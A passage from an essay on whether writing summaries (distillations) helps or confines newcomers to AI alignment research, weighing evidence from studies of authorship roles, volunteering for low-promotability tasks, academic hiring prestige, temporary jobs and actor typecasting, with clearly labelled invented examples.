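Of the contributions that PLoS authors declared, writing and conceiving the research were the most strongly correlated, at 0.71. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that the people who write a paper usually direct the research. It also means that people who only write are unusual. An adjunct distiller would score high on writing and low on everything else, a pattern that none of the three roles has.

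The data are poorly suited to finding such people. PLoS authors could tick "wrote the paper" whether they had produced the first draft or revised a few paragraphs, and Robinson-Garcia and colleagues think this ambiguity made the model's predictions about writing less accurate. For papers outside PLoS, the model used only bibliographic data, so, like Xu and colleagues' L ratio, it could misclassify a student who wrote up her professor's ideas as a leader. Someone who distils research on a forum but doesn't publish in journals would not be in the data.

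Junior researchers' roles also vary a good deal by field. In the life-science sample, supporting juniors were middle authors on almost three-quarters of their papers, and specialized juniors on half. The physicists in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, by contrast, were first or only author on about two-thirds of their papers in their first few years. This fell to about 20 per cent by the fifteenth year, as they increasingly appeared elsewhere in the author list as helpers or supervisors. Starting in small roles and moving to larger ones is therefore customary in some fields but not a requirement of research careers, and alignment need not copy it.

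### Careers spent without leading a paper

The risk of staying in a minor role seems to have grown. In *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2018) studied scientists in astronomy, ecology and robotics over half a century and, unlike Robinson-Garcia and colleagues, compared them by when they entered their field. According to The Scientist's *Scientists Don't Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore*, the records covered more than 100,000 people, who were counted as entering a field when they first published in its main journals.

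Half of the academic scientists who entered the field in the 1960s had left after 35 years, while half of those who entered in the 2010s had left after only five. Over the same period, the share who spent their whole career as supporting authors, without ever leading a publication, rose from 25 to 60 per cent. AdjunctNation's *New Study* describes these supporting authors as a growing temporary workforce of technicians, research associates and postdoctoral researchers. In Lab Manager's *'Dropout' Rate for Academic Scientists Has Risen Sharply in Past 50 Years*, Milojević says that universities aren't set up to offer them long-term careers.

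Some of this rise would have happened even if supervisors had treated juniors as before, because each paper has only one lead author. In a field where everyone is an author on three papers, two authors per paper would mean 1.5 lead places per person, enough for everyone to have one. With six authors per paper, there would be half a lead place per person, and at least half the field would never lead a paper, however talented they were.

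Short careers have a similar effect. A person who helps with two papers and then moves to industry has had only two chances to lead, and recent entrants have had less time to lead. So Milojević and colleagues' figures don't show that 60 per cent of newcomers tried to lead and failed. Some never wanted to lead, and "leaving" only means that a person stopped appearing in the journals the study covered.

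Still, when lead positions are scarce, good work in a minor role does less to help someone who wants to lead, because more people who do good work are competing for each vacancy. Permanent faculty posts are also scarce in theoretical high-energy physics, where *Competition and survival in modern academia* (2025) reports that their number has not kept up with the growth in doctorates and temporary researchers. Milojević and colleagues found that productive beginners did somewhat better, but that early productivity, citations and collaboration did not predict well who would last.

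Agnes can post on the alignment forums alone without waiting for a lead position, but she may have to wait for a mentor or a salary.

### What beginners contribute to a team

One justification for giving newcomers only minor tasks is that they can't yet do anything original. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, offer some evidence against this. They analysed 28 million papers from 1971 to 2020 and worked out what fraction of each paper's authors had never published before. They then compared this with the paper's disruption score, which is meant to tell whether later researchers build on a paper in place of the work before it, or alongside that work:

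*D* = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*) / (*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ* + *Nₖ*)

Here *Nᵢ* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *Nⱼ* the number that cite both, and *Nₖ* the number that cite only its references. If those numbers are 10, 2 and 8, the score is 8/20, or 0.4. A score of 1 would mean that every later paper counted cites the paper without citing any of its references.

Teams with more beginners wrote more disruptive papers. This held in all five decades, in teams of every size and in each of the 146 disciplines with enough papers to test. Teams that combined beginners with early-career colleagues scored higher on disruption than teams that combined them with senior ones, and teams made up entirely of beginners scored highest.

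The relationship is weak, however. The correlation was 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation between papers. The formula may also account for part of the correlation. Kamal and Baten found that teams with many beginners cite less popular papers, which fewer later researchers will cite in turn. In the example above, if 3 later papers, rather than 8, cited the references but not the paper, the score would rise from 0.4 to 0.53 without any change in the paper. But a second measure, based on unusual combinations of journals in a paper's references, gave the same result, and later citations can't affect that measure.

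Three students may have carried out their professor's unusual plan, so having many beginners on a team doesn't mean that beginners had the ideas. The result for teams made up only of beginners is harder to explain that way, although a supervisor can shape a project without being listed as an author. Kamal and Baten describe their findings as correlations, and they didn't track the beginners' later careers. They also found that papers with more beginners generally received fewer citations, so bold early research may not help a beginner's career even when it helps the field.

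At most, the study undermines the idea that a newcomer has to serve a long time before she can do anything new. It gives a mentor reason to let Agnes try a small question of her own after one or two write-ups, but not to expect that the work will establish her reputation.

### Starting in a minor role and staying in one

Most researchers in the life sciences start with work that somebody else has planned, and the large differences in who stays in research appear between 5 and 15 years after the first publication. A newcomer to alignment who spends six weeks, or even a year, on a distillation is still well short of that stage. These studies found no evidence that a short period of summary work at the beginning does lasting damage, which supports advising newcomers to start there, provided they later move on to other work.

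The evidence about staying in specialized and supporting roles is more discouraging, but harder to interpret. Early-career researchers in these roles were much less likely to reach the next stage. The cut-off in the data explains some of the gap, and differences between the researchers may explain some too, but a gap of 84 against 16 per cent is large enough that the roles themselves could well have an effect. The example of the apprentice at the wrapping machine shows how such an effect could arise without any ill will.

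The juniors who did best over the long run did plenty of hands-on work and also helped conceive and write up the research, while those with a small part in everything mostly dropped out. If the same is true in alignment, having a say in what she writes would help Agnes's later chances as well as her standing, because it would give her some practice at research. Repeatedly polishing a mentor's posts to his instructions would give her very little practice, even if he is pleased with the results.

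## Who ends up doing undervalued work

Agnes may not get to choose what she writes, because that depends on which tasks come her way. One of two equally able newcomers may do more summary work because she volunteers or says yes more often, or because other people ask her more often. The third premise, that the field steers newcomers more strongly if they lack elite credentials, could be true in either case.

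Agnes may do most of a mentor's write-ups because Ruth turns them down, or because the mentor never offers them to Ruth. The most detailed experiments on who is asked to do undervalued work and who agrees compare women with men, so the case about credentials has to start with those experiments.

### A request to the whole faculty

In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (2017), Babcock, Recalde and colleagues studied tasks that help an organisation but do little for the career of the person who does them. To check that academics agree on which tasks these are, they surveyed 48 faculty members at Carnegie Mellon University. Each ranked four ways an assistant professor seeking promotion could spend 50 extra hours in a semester: working on a research paper, giving conference talks, revising the undergraduate curriculum, or sitting on the faculty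 senate. Almost 90 per cent ranked both research tasks above the other two.

Babcock and colleagues then looked at who agrees to do such work. At a large public university, the chair of the faculty senate emails the whole faculty each year to ask for committee members. In 2012–13 the email went to 3,271 people, of whom 92 per cent never replied and only 3.7 per cent volunteered. Among women, 7.0 per cent volunteered, compared with 2.6 per cent of men, and the gap remained after they allowed for rank and field. Women made up a quarter of the faculty and, at those rates, nearly half of the volunteers.

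Everyone received a request, so this gap must come from how people responded, not from the chair asking women more often. The emails don't show why women and men responded differently. Women at that university may have cared more about how it was run, or felt that somebody had to volunteer and nobody else would.

### The waiting game

To separate these explanations, Babcock and colleagues designed a game whose task had no content to like or dislike. They recruited 150 students at the University of Pittsburgh to play ten rounds. In each round, a computer put them into anonymous groups of three and gave them two minutes, during which anyone could end the round by clicking a button. If nobody clicked, all three earned $1. If somebody clicked, that person earned $1.25 and the other two earned $2 each.

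A player who expects nobody else to click earns more by clicking ($1.25 instead of $1), but if she expects someone else to click, she earns more by waiting for the $2. Most players waited, and two-thirds of the clicks came in the last two seconds. If everyone decided at the last moment, cared only about money and reasoned in the same way, clicking and waiting would pay equally well on average when each player clicked 23 per cent of the time. Groups would then find a volunteer in a little over half of the rounds, but the real groups found one in 84 per cent.

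On average, women volunteered 3.4 times in ten rounds and men volunteered 2.3 times. Everyone was offered the same payments and nobody could see who had clicked, so neither skill nor reputation can explain the difference.

### Beliefs about who will give in

One possible explanation is that the women were more generous or more cautious. Babcock and colleagues measured altruism, attitude to risk, agreeableness and nonconformity after the game, but accounting for these traits reduced the gap in each round only from 11 to 9 percentage points. Because questionnaires can miss the trait that matters, the researchers ran the game again with 117 new students in all-women or all-men sessions. Nobody mentioned gender, but the players could see who else was in the room.

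In the single-sex sessions, the gap vanished. Women volunteered 2.71 times on average and men 2.67 times, and groups of women found a volunteer no more often than groups of men. Women volunteered less than they had in the mixed sessions, and men volunteered more. A stronger taste for volunteering among women can't explain this change, because it would have persisted in the all-female sessions. Babcock and colleagues concluded that players in the mixed sessions expected women to give in first. Men in those sessions could hold back in the hope that a woman would click, which wasn't possible in all-male groups.

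This is a good argument, but the statistical evidence for it is less conclusive than the averages suggest. The explanation requires the gap to differ between mixed and single-sex sessions, and the direct test of that difference gave a *p*-value of 0.066. If the type of session had no effect on the gap, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Babcock and colleagues also tested whether both sexes are kinder to men, which would also make women volunteer less among women and men volunteer more among men. In an experiment, 42 students chose between ways of sharing money and were no more generous to men than to women.

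Another group of students earned money for predicting who had volunteered in an earlier mixed session. They correctly expected women to volunteer more often than men, but by only about two percentage points (30.8 per cent against 28.7 per cent), when the actual gap was 11. Babcock and colleagues suggest that a small difference in expectations may be enough to determine who volunteers. That is plausible in a waiting game, where each player tries to outlast the others, but the experiments do not demonstrate it.

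### When someone chooses whom to ask

In the next version, a fourth player saw photographs of the other three and asked one of them to click. She could not click herself but earned $2 if anyone did and $1 if nobody did, so she had reason to ask whoever seemed most likely to agree. All 80 participants stated whom they would ask before learning their roles. Over ten rounds, they chose each woman 11.1 times on average and each man 8.7 times.

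In mixed-sex groups, requesters picked any given woman 39 per cent of the time and any given man 27 per cent. Male and female requesters favoured women equally. Requests raised the share of people who clicked from 14 per cent for both sexes to 76 per cent for women and 51 per cent for men.

The gaps in being asked and in accepting multiply. A woman in a mixed group had a 39 per cent chance of being asked and about a 76 per cent chance of accepting if asked, so her chance of doing the task on request was roughly 30 per cent. For a man it was about 14 per cent. Women therefore did the task on request about twice as often as men, even though neither gap alone was much more than one and a half to one. The calculation is rough because the acceptance rates come from all the groups, not just the mixed ones.

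The evidence is also firmer on acceptance than on requests. There were only four sessions, and the *p*-value for the request gap was 0.070 when Babcock and colleagues allowed for students in the same session influencing one another.

A mentor who needs a write-up is in much the same position as the requester. Expecting Agnes to say yes is enough to keep him asking her, even if he doesn't think badly of her or think that she writes well.

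### Later experiments

In a follow-up with 160 students, Babcock, Recalde and Vesterlund (2017) replaced the photographs with short written profiles and, in half of the sessions, let requesters fine the person they had asked. Women again received more requests, about 11 each against fewer than 9 for men, but this time only male requesters favoured women. Women also agreed more often, by 6 percentage points without fines and 18 with them, though the gap in acceptance was only marginally significant. The possibility of a fine did not reliably widen the gap in either requests or acceptance. However, most requesters who were refused imposed no fine, so this is a weak test of what it would be like to refuse a supervisor who writes references.

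*Using Social Recognition to Address the Gender Difference in Volunteering* also found a gender gap in the basic version of its experimental game, and publicly praising volunteers reduced the gap.

The clearest failure to replicate comes from South Korea. In *Experience in the Same-Gender Environments and Low-Promotability Tasks*, Choi, Jung and Kim (2026) found that women in mixed groups did not volunteer more than men overall. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran the game with 150 students, keeping the payoffs in the same proportions. Each player saw silhouettes of the others, so everyone knew the make-up of the group.

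Choi and colleagues also asked the students to imagine assigning the task as a supervisor. When the choice was between two men and one woman, about 77 per cent picked a man, compared with 67 per cent expected by chance. When it was between one man and two women, 52 per cent picked the man, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. These students preferred to give the task to men, whereas requesters in Pittsburgh had asked women more often.

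Choi and colleagues report that women volunteered more than men in mixed groups if they had played in single-sex groups first. They suggest that women dislike not knowing what the others will do, and volunteer to end the uncertainty. But the evidence is thin. The simple comparison between women and men in those rounds was not significant, and the pattern came close to significance (*p* = 0.057) only when the model also included answers from a post-game survey.

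The Korean game also differed from the original in that players made a single choice without a countdown and never learned whether their group had succeeded, so they could not compete to wait longest. The imaginary supervisor earned nothing by choosing someone who would agree, so her choice may show who she thought ought to do the task rather than who she thought would. Still, the result makes it hard to treat women's volunteering as a constant. If expectations drive it, they vary from place to place and need not always concern gender.

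Researchers at Shenzhen University and Renmin University have registered another trial, *Gender Differences in Communication about Tasks with Low Promotability* (2025), in which people can talk before they allocate the task. It runs until January 2027.

Evidence from real workplaces supports the view that who gets asked matters, though it concerns sought-after tasks rather than undervalued ones. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl (2025), in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, analysed more than 10,000 investment projects and found that much of the promotion gap between male and female bankers came from who led project teams. Male supervisors favoured men for these roles, although women wanted them just as much. Much of the gap disappeared after a new chief executive arrived.

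The same thing could happen to Agnes even if nobody pushes summaries on her. If mentors offer the experiments to Ruth, Agnes may be left with the summaries.

### When the writer learns something

Unlike clicking a button, which teaches the player nothing, writing a summary can teach its author a great deal. That learning changes the game, and the payoffs determine when it is enough to remove the dilemma.

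Suppose three newcomers in a reading group all want a summary of a difficult paper, and one of them writes it. Let *b* be what each gains from having the summary, *c* what the writer loses by having less time for other work, and *L* what she learns from writing it beyond what she would learn from reading someone else's. Compared with having no summary, the writer gains *b* − *c* + *L* and each of the others gains *b*.

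She prefers writing it herself to letting someone else do it if *L* is greater than *c*. She prefers writing it to going without if *b* + *L* is greater than *c*. So everyone wants a summary but hopes that someone else will write it only when

*c* − *b* < *L* < *c*

If *L* is below this range, nobody writes, even if no one else will. If it is above, everybody wants to write, and the group has to choose who does. In Babcock and colleagues' game, *b* was $1, *c* was $0.75 and *L* was zero. The table keeps *b* and *c* at those values and changes *L*. The last column repeats the calculation that gave 23 per cent for the original game.

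| Value of what the author learns | Author earns | Each reader earns | How often each player volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.25 | $2 | 23% |
| $0.25 | $1.50 | $2 | 44% |
| $0.50 | $1.75 | $2 | 65% |
| $1 | $2.25 | $2 | 100% |

If writing a summary teaches the writer more than $0.75 worth, the dilemma disappears, and a mentor who asks Agnes to write it is doing her a favour. But if her first summary teaches her $1 worth and each later one teaches her half as much as the one before, the dilemma returns with the second, which leaves her worse off than if someone else had written it. Her time also becomes more valuable as she learns to do other things, which raises *c*.

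People also differ in what they give up to write a summary. Suppose either newcomer would learn $0.50 worth from writing one. Ruth would have to take time away from an experiment, which she values at $0.75, while Agnes would give up evenings of reading alone, which she values at $0.25. The summary is then a sacrifice for Ruth and a gain for Agnes, so Agnes should volunteer every time, even if nobody expects it of her.

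She would write more summaries than Ruth, consistent with the third premise, but each one would leave her better off. If anything is unfair, it would be that nobody has offered her a place on an experiment, which is why she gives up so little by writing them.

### From gender to credentials

The explanation based on beliefs does not depend on gender. Group members only need a visible sign to guess who will give in, and the name of a university could be one. Babcock and colleagues' data contain a faint hint of this. The students who predicted other people's behaviour also saw whether each player was born in the United States. They expected American-born players to be 3.9 percentage points less likely to volunteer than players born abroad, a bigger difference than they expected between men and women. But the difference by birthplace was clear under only one of the two methods for measuring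 predictions, and being born abroad is very different from lacking credentials.

However, in the game with photographs, a student received almost three more requests over the ten rounds for each person in the room who said they had communicated with her. Few of the students had spoken to each other before, so the estimate is based on only a few people. But if mentors also ask people they know, Ruth may get more requests than Agnes, including requests for dull work.

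The comparison also fails because people's stakes differ outside the laboratory. Every player in the experiment faced the same payoffs, so their incentives gave no reason to believe that women would volunteer. Agnes has fewer alternatives, which does give a mentor reason to expect her to agree. He is probably right, and each time she says yes, he has more reason to ask again. Experimenters could test whether credentials have a separate effect by running the same game with profiles that name each player's university.

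### Prestige in hiring, help and outreach

Credentials matter for academic jobs. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors at doctorate-granting American universities from 2011 to 2020. Of those with American doctorates, 80 per cent had trained at 20.4 per cent of the universities, and five universities had trained about one in eight.

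To measure prestige, Wapman and colleagues ranked a university highly if other highly ranked universities hired its graduates. Depending on the field, 5 to 23 per cent of professors worked somewhere more prestigious than where they had trained. Part of this result comes from the method, which selects the ranking in which the fewest people move up. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the hires at random, without changing how many professors each university hired or how many of its graduates were hired, and ranked the universities again. In 94 of 107 fields, the real hierarchy was steeper than the shuffled ones.

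The disadvantage continued after hiring. Professors from universities that train few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave in a given year. Less rewarding tasks could be one reason, but so could poorer employers or less research funding. The data cover only jobs, so they can't separate these explanations.

A steep hierarchy does not prove favouritism either. Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* that employers could hire on merit and still take many more people from famous universities, if those universities admit stronger students or train them better. But Wapman and colleagues cite earlier research in which papers from prestigious institutions fared better when reviewers could see the authors' names, which suggests that a prestigious name itself helps. They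 also warn that "pedigree is not destiny", since individual careers vary widely.

A prestigious job also brings more junior staff. In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) attributed much of the higher publication output of professors at elite universities to their extra graduate students and postdoctoral researchers rather than to talent. According to *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023), they compared 778 mid-career researchers in matched pairs, in which one had moved to a place with more funded junior staff and the other to a place with fewer.

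That finding fits poorly with a simple version of the third premise. The professors gained from large groups, but the members of those groups did not publish much more than juniors elsewhere. Ruth is more likely than Agnes to get into a famous researcher's group, and she could spend her time there carrying out small parts of his plans. Her credentials would still help her leave for something better.

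The closest academic parallel to summary work is outreach, in which scientists explain their subject to the public. Ecklund, James and Lincoln (2012), in *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach*, interviewed 97 scientists about it. They found that outreach was stratified by gender and depended on what universities and disciplines reward and how scientists judged their own skills. This supports the idea that some people do more of the explaining than others. But every interviewee worked at a top research university, so the study cannot compare people with and without elite credentials.

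None of these studies links credentials to summary work. Wapman and colleagues had no data on tasks, Zhang and colleagues counted junior staff without recording which of them did the writing, and the volunteering experiments did not vary credentials. Wapman and colleagues also lacked data on social class, so they could not test whether coming from a poorer background matters separately from attending a less famous university.

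The early record from alignment does not fill this gap either. The Stanford trial admitted only candidates with a recommendation and required all participants to write a distillation, whatever their credentials.

Testing the premise properly would require matching entrants' credentials with the tasks that programmes and mentors offered them and the tasks they accepted. A list of who wrote summaries would not show whether mentors had asked some entrants more often or other entrants had refused more often.

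### Ruth and Agnes in the same group

Suppose Ruth and Agnes join the same small research group, and the mentor regularly needs someone to write up his ideas. If credentials had as strong an effect on who is asked and who accepts as gender did in Pittsburgh, Agnes would do about two write-ups for every one of Ruth's. The mentor might not notice, since each request would be reasonable and Agnes would usually agree.

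At first, writing summaries for her mentor may suit the junior researcher. She learns how he thinks, and she has little else to do. After several write-ups she learns less from each one, but by then he is used to asking her, and Ruth is busy with an experiment.

Babcock and colleagues point out that such a pattern can sustain itself. People who spend less time on promotable tasks produce less work that counts toward promotion, so giving them the other tasks begins to look efficient. After a year, Ruth has run two experiments and Agnes has a folder of write-ups. When the mentor plans the next project, he puts Ruth in charge because she has more experience, and asks Agnes to write the introduction.

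## How to tell whether an entry task helps or hinders a career

After a year in the same group, Ruth is running a project and Agnes is writing its introduction. It's tempting to conclude that the write-ups held Agnes back, but that depends on how she would have done without them. The fourth premise is a claim about cause, so testing it means comparing two chances for the same person:

effect = *P*(original research after summary work) − *P*(original research in the comparison case)

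The comparison case is what she would realistically have done with the same weeks. Summary work confines her if the effect is negative.

Agnes either writes the summaries or doesn't, so nobody can observe how her career would go in both cases. Any estimate of the effect has to compare her with people who did the opposite, and its accuracy depends on how closely they resemble her.

The formula also needs a time limit. Suppose a newcomer writes summaries for six months, which delays her first research project by the same amount. She counts as a failure at one year but as a success at three, so anyone relying on a short study could mistake a delay for confinement.

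### What she would have done instead

A newcomer assigned summary work might otherwise have joined a research project with a mentor. There she would have practised choosing and narrowing a question, with someone experienced to stop her from wasting a month on a bad one. Summary work usually compares poorly with this, but mentored places are scarce.

A junior researcher might instead repeat a published experiment or write software for a research team. Someone else has usually chosen the question in these tasks too. The tasks differ mostly in what she learns. If she repeats an experiment, she learns how to run one, and if she doesn't get the original result, she has a finding of her own. If she summarises papers, she reads more widely and has a reason to write to their authors. Which task prepares her better probably depends on whether she wants to do experimental or conceptual research.

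Or she might not have entered the field at all. She would have kept her job, read in the evenings and perhaps applied again the following year. Her chance of doing research would have been low but not zero, since some people enter the field later.

The figures in this table are invented. They give Agnes's chance of doing original research within three years, depending on how she spends the next three months.

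| What Agnes does | Chance of later research | Effect of summary work compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Mentored research project | 45% | −20 points |
| Replication or engineering | 30% | −5 points |
| No entry | 10% | +15 points |
| Summary work | 25% | – |

The same task hinders her by 20 points or helps her by 15, depending on the alternative it is compared with. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about distillation and still disagree about whether it holds newcomers back. A researcher who started on a mentored project is likely to compare distillation with that kind of project, while an organiser who has just rejected a hundred applicants is likely to compare it with having no entry task at all.

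A newcomer can usually only guess at her alternatives. Without summary work, Agnes might have a 10 per cent chance of a mentored project, a 30 per cent chance of another entry task and a 60 per cent chance of no entry. If those alternatives carry a 45, 30 and 10 per cent chance of later research, her overall chance is 0.1 × 45 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.6 × 10, or 19.5 per cent. Summary work raises it by 5.5 points, to 25 per cent. If Ruth's chances of the same three alternatives are 70, 20 and 10 per cent, she has a 38.5 per cent chance of later research without summary work, which lowers it by 13.5 points.

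On these figures, advice to distil is good for Agnes and bad for Ruth, though both would learn the same things from it.

That doesn't excuse every organisation that gives Agnes summaries to write. If a programme has a research place free and offers her summaries instead, they should be compared with the research place, and they leave her 20 points worse off. The programme can't defend itself by saying she would otherwise have had nothing, because it could have offered her the research place.

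### How selection can look like harm

Another invented example shows why counting what became of summary writers isn't enough. Of 100 newcomers, 40 each have a 50 per cent chance of later leading research and the other 60 each have a 10 per cent chance, whatever task they start with. Mentors can identify the stronger group only imperfectly, so they place 30 of the stronger newcomers and 10 of the weaker ones in research, and give everyone else summary work.

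| First task | Stronger newcomers | Weaker newcomers | Later research leads | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 30 | 10 | 15 + 1 = 16 | 40% |
| Summary work | 10 | 50 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 17% |

People who started in research are more than twice as likely to succeed as those who started by writing summaries, even though the starting task changed nobody's chances. If summary work had raised every writer's chance by five points, only about 22 per cent of the writers would have succeeded, and a careless reader would still conclude that the work had held them back.

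If the mentors had assigned the 40 research places by lot, both tasks would on average have had the same mix of people, and both success rates would have been 26 per cent. Comparing newcomers only with others who were equally strong would also remove the false gap. But mentors judge partly from unrecorded conversations and hunches, so researchers studying the careers later can rarely group people as the mentors did. For the same reason, the large difference in progression between leaders and supporting researchers in the life sciences may reflect who was given each role rather than the effect of the role itself.

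Selection can also make summary work look more helpful to a career than it is. If the people who write distillations without being asked are mostly determined ones, many of them will go on to do research, and some would have done so without writing one.

### Ways the work could matter

Summary work takes time from whatever a newcomer would otherwise have done. It can also settle what she is known for. If people first hear of her as someone who explains well, they will think of her when they need an explanation. They may not consider her for research, even if they don't doubt she could do it.

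The most serious drawback of summary work may be the practice a junior researcher misses. The papers she summarises start from questions that turned out to be worth asking, so she never has to choose between five questions, four of which will lead nowhere, or decide when to give one up. She can become excellent at judging finished arguments without learning how to start one of her own.

A junior researcher also gains knowledge from summary work. To explain a proof, she has to understand each step, and a step she can't explain may be one the author never justified, which gives her a question of her own. She may get to know the author, who has good reason to answer an email from someone explaining his paper. She can show the finished summary to a stranger, who can read it in twenty minutes and learn more about her than from a list of courses.

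The value of these benefits also depends on what the junior researcher would have had otherwise. Meeting a senior researcher helps a great deal if they would have met nobody, but very little if they would have had a mentor anyway.

Each summary helps Agnes less than the one before, so the first can improve her chances and the sixth can reduce them. A study that records only whether people ever wrote summaries could average these effects and find no overall effect.

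### Temporary jobs in Detroit

Nobody has randomly assigned some alignment newcomers to research and others to writing summaries. Economists have studied a similar question, and they have long disagreed about whether temporary jobs, which are relatively easy to get and soon over, help people get better ones.

In *Do Temporary-Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?* (2010), Autor and Houseman studied a Detroit welfare programme that assigned people to job-placement contractors almost at random. People who applied for benefits had to look for work through one of these contractors, most of which were non-profit organisations. In each district, the city sent applicants to the contractors in rotation, so a person's contractor depended on the date she applied. The contractors offered much the same help but differed in how often they placed people with temporary agencies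 and how often they placed them with employers who hired them directly.

Contractors in the same district therefore had similar clients but placed them in different jobs. Suppose one contractor places ten more of every hundred clients in direct-hire jobs than another does, and the two otherwise treat their clients the same way. If the first contractor's clients earn an average of $49 more per quarter, each extra placement must add about $490 per quarter to that client's earnings. An instrumental-variables estimate follows this reasoning, using only the differences in people's jobs that came from the rotation.

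Autor and Houseman applied this method to 37,161 spells in the programme between 1999 and 2003, 94 per cent of them women's. Over a follow-up period of nearly two years, direct-hire placements raised earnings by $493 per quarter, while temporary placements lowered them by $235. The loss was only weakly significant, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain of more than $5 per quarter.

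In an ordinary comparison, by contrast, people who took temporary jobs earned $407 more per quarter than people whom the programme hadn't placed, after allowing for age, race and work history. Autor and Houseman think that the people who found jobs were probably more skilled and motivated to begin with. Selection therefore seems to have made useless jobs look helpful, whereas in the invented example it made a task look harmful when it wasn't.

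Selection may not explain the whole reversal, because the rotation shows the effect only on people whose job depended on which contractor they got. Temporary work may have helped others.

Autor and Houseman point out that a poor job holds someone back only if it takes the place of something better. This apparently happened in Detroit. Early in the follow-up period, a temporary placement raised a person's quarterly earnings from temporary work by $157 but lowered those from direct-hire jobs by $427. Without the placement, many of these people would have kept looking and found more stable work.

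If summary work is similar, it could leave Agnes worse off than no entry at all, the comparison that should favour it most. This would happen if a paid series of write-ups stopped her from applying for research places and then led to no further work. Like Agnes, the people whose jobs depended most on the contractor probably had few contacts of their own. Ruth can find a project whatever a programme assigns her, so the programme's choice matters less to her.

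Summary work will probably help a career more than the Detroit jobs did. A temporary worker on a production line leaves with little to show the next employer, whereas the writer of a distillation can show a piece with her name on it. Writing one also teaches her about the subject she wants to work in, and if she writes in the evenings, she can keep applying elsewhere. But an adjunct distiller who writes unsigned notes all day for one researcher loses most of these advantages.

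### Temporary contracts in Britain

Some temporary jobs are trials for permanent ones. In *Temporary Jobs*, Booth, Francesconi and Frank (2000) separated seasonal and casual jobs from fixed-term contracts, which are more common in professional and technical work. They followed 1,740 men and 1,981 women in a British household survey from 1991 to 1997.

The table gives their estimates of how much less people earned after ten years of full-time experience if they had held one temporary job rather than only permanent ones.

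| Temporary job held | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal or casual | 12.3% less | 8.8% less |
| Fixed-term contract | 5% less | 0.4% less |

As people gained experience, the loss from a fixed-term contract shrank, and almost disappeared for women, while the loss from a seasonal or casual job grew.

Booth and colleagues suggest that a fixed-term contract can serve as probation that lets the employer see how someone works before deciding whether to keep her. Seasonal and casual jobs are unlikely to work that way. Among men, 38 per cent of those on fixed-term contracts moved into permanent work during the study, against 28 per cent of those in seasonal or casual jobs. Of all who moved, about 70 per cent stayed with the same employer.

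For women, the two rates were almost the same, 36 and 34 per cent, though their later wages were not. Getting a permanent job evidently doesn't guarantee that someone catches up, so a study of summary writers that measured only whether they ever did any research could miss a lasting disadvantage.

These results suggest that it matters who assigns summary work and what else that person can offer. A mentor who reads a newcomer's distillation and can then give her a research place is using the task as a probation, as Hubinger did in the Stanford trial. An organisation that needs its website explained but does no research is closer to an employer hiring temporary staff, since it has no research place to offer afterwards.

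A distillation is a weaker trial than a fixed-term contract, however. An employer can watch an engineer on such a contract do the job he may offer her permanently. A mentor who reads a distillation sees how well its writer understands and explains a topic, but learns little about how well she chooses research questions. He might reasonably ask for another trial before trusting her with a project.

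Booth and colleagues could not compare people assigned to jobs at random. They used statistical corrections to remove lasting differences between people and between jobs, but these would miss people whose prospects were already worsening for other reasons when they took a temporary job. Autor and Houseman warn that such methods may not fully separate the effect of a job from the motives and skills that led someone to take it. In the published article, *Temporary jobs* (2002), Booth and colleagues report only "some evidence" that fixed-term contracts are a stepping stone. *Atypical Jobs*, a later and similar American analysis, reports findings for temporary workers that resemble those for British workers on fixed-term contracts.

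The British and Detroit estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they use different comparison cases. Booth and colleagues measured the wage loss relative to starting in a permanent job, which is like comparing summary work with a mentored project. Autor and Houseman compared having a placement with having none. A man who earns 5 per cent less than if he had started in a permanent job may still be far better off than if he had started with no job.

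### Typecast actors

Actors worry that one successful role will decide all their later roles, and a newcomer to research might have the same worry about writing a successful explainer. Zuckerman, Kim and colleagues (2002) studied this in *Robust Identities or Non-Entities?*, using records of 32,141 film actors who worked between 1992 and 1994. They looked at how much each actor had concentrated on one genre and whether they appeared in another film between 1995 and 1997.

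To measure concentration, they shuffled the actors among the roles a thousand times and checked how often chance alone produced a record like the real one. An actor whose seven films were all action films scored close to 1, because a record like that came up only about once in a thousand shuffles.

The study compared actors of average and high concentration, holding constant factors such as number of films, prominence of roles and box-office takings. High concentration raised the chance of working again from 16.4 to 21.3 per cent for novices, whose first film came out in 1992 or later, but lowered it from 38.4 to 33.5 per cent for veterans.

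Zuckerman and colleagues explain the difference by what casting directors can tell from a short list of credits. An unknown actor who has played a policeman, a clown and a duke may be versatile or may have failed at three kinds of role, but one who has played three policemen can at least play policemen. Once people know that an actor is competent, they take varied roles as a sign of range and similar roles as a sign of narrow ability.

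In interviews, actors and agents described how typecasting can help or hinder a career. One agent compared it to "a foot-in-the-door". A casting director recalled an actress, now winning awards almost every year, whom he had wanted from the start for a lead that might have been written for her. The film-makers refused because they didn't think she would be believable.

Success for the actors meant finding any film work, often more of the same kind, but premise 4 concerns moving from one kind of work to another. Their success therefore doesn't show that newcomers to alignment should become known for explaining. The results for action films separate these two outcomes. High concentration in action films raised an actor's chance of working mainly in them later from 5.3 to 22.7 per cent, and lowered the chance of getting a more varied or different set of roles from 17.4 to 11.8 per cent. By analogy,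 a reputation for explaining would bring Agnes many more offers to explain and slightly fewer to do research.

Even that loss is uncertain. Of the eight genres that Zuckerman and colleagues tested, only action and comedy showed a clear overall drop in work outside the genre, although the drop tended to be larger for veterans. The data also leave out roles that actors turned down, and actors who concentrated in one genre may have differed from the others in talent or looks. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that typecasting explains their pattern better than differences in skill do, but they had no equivalent of Detroit's rotation.

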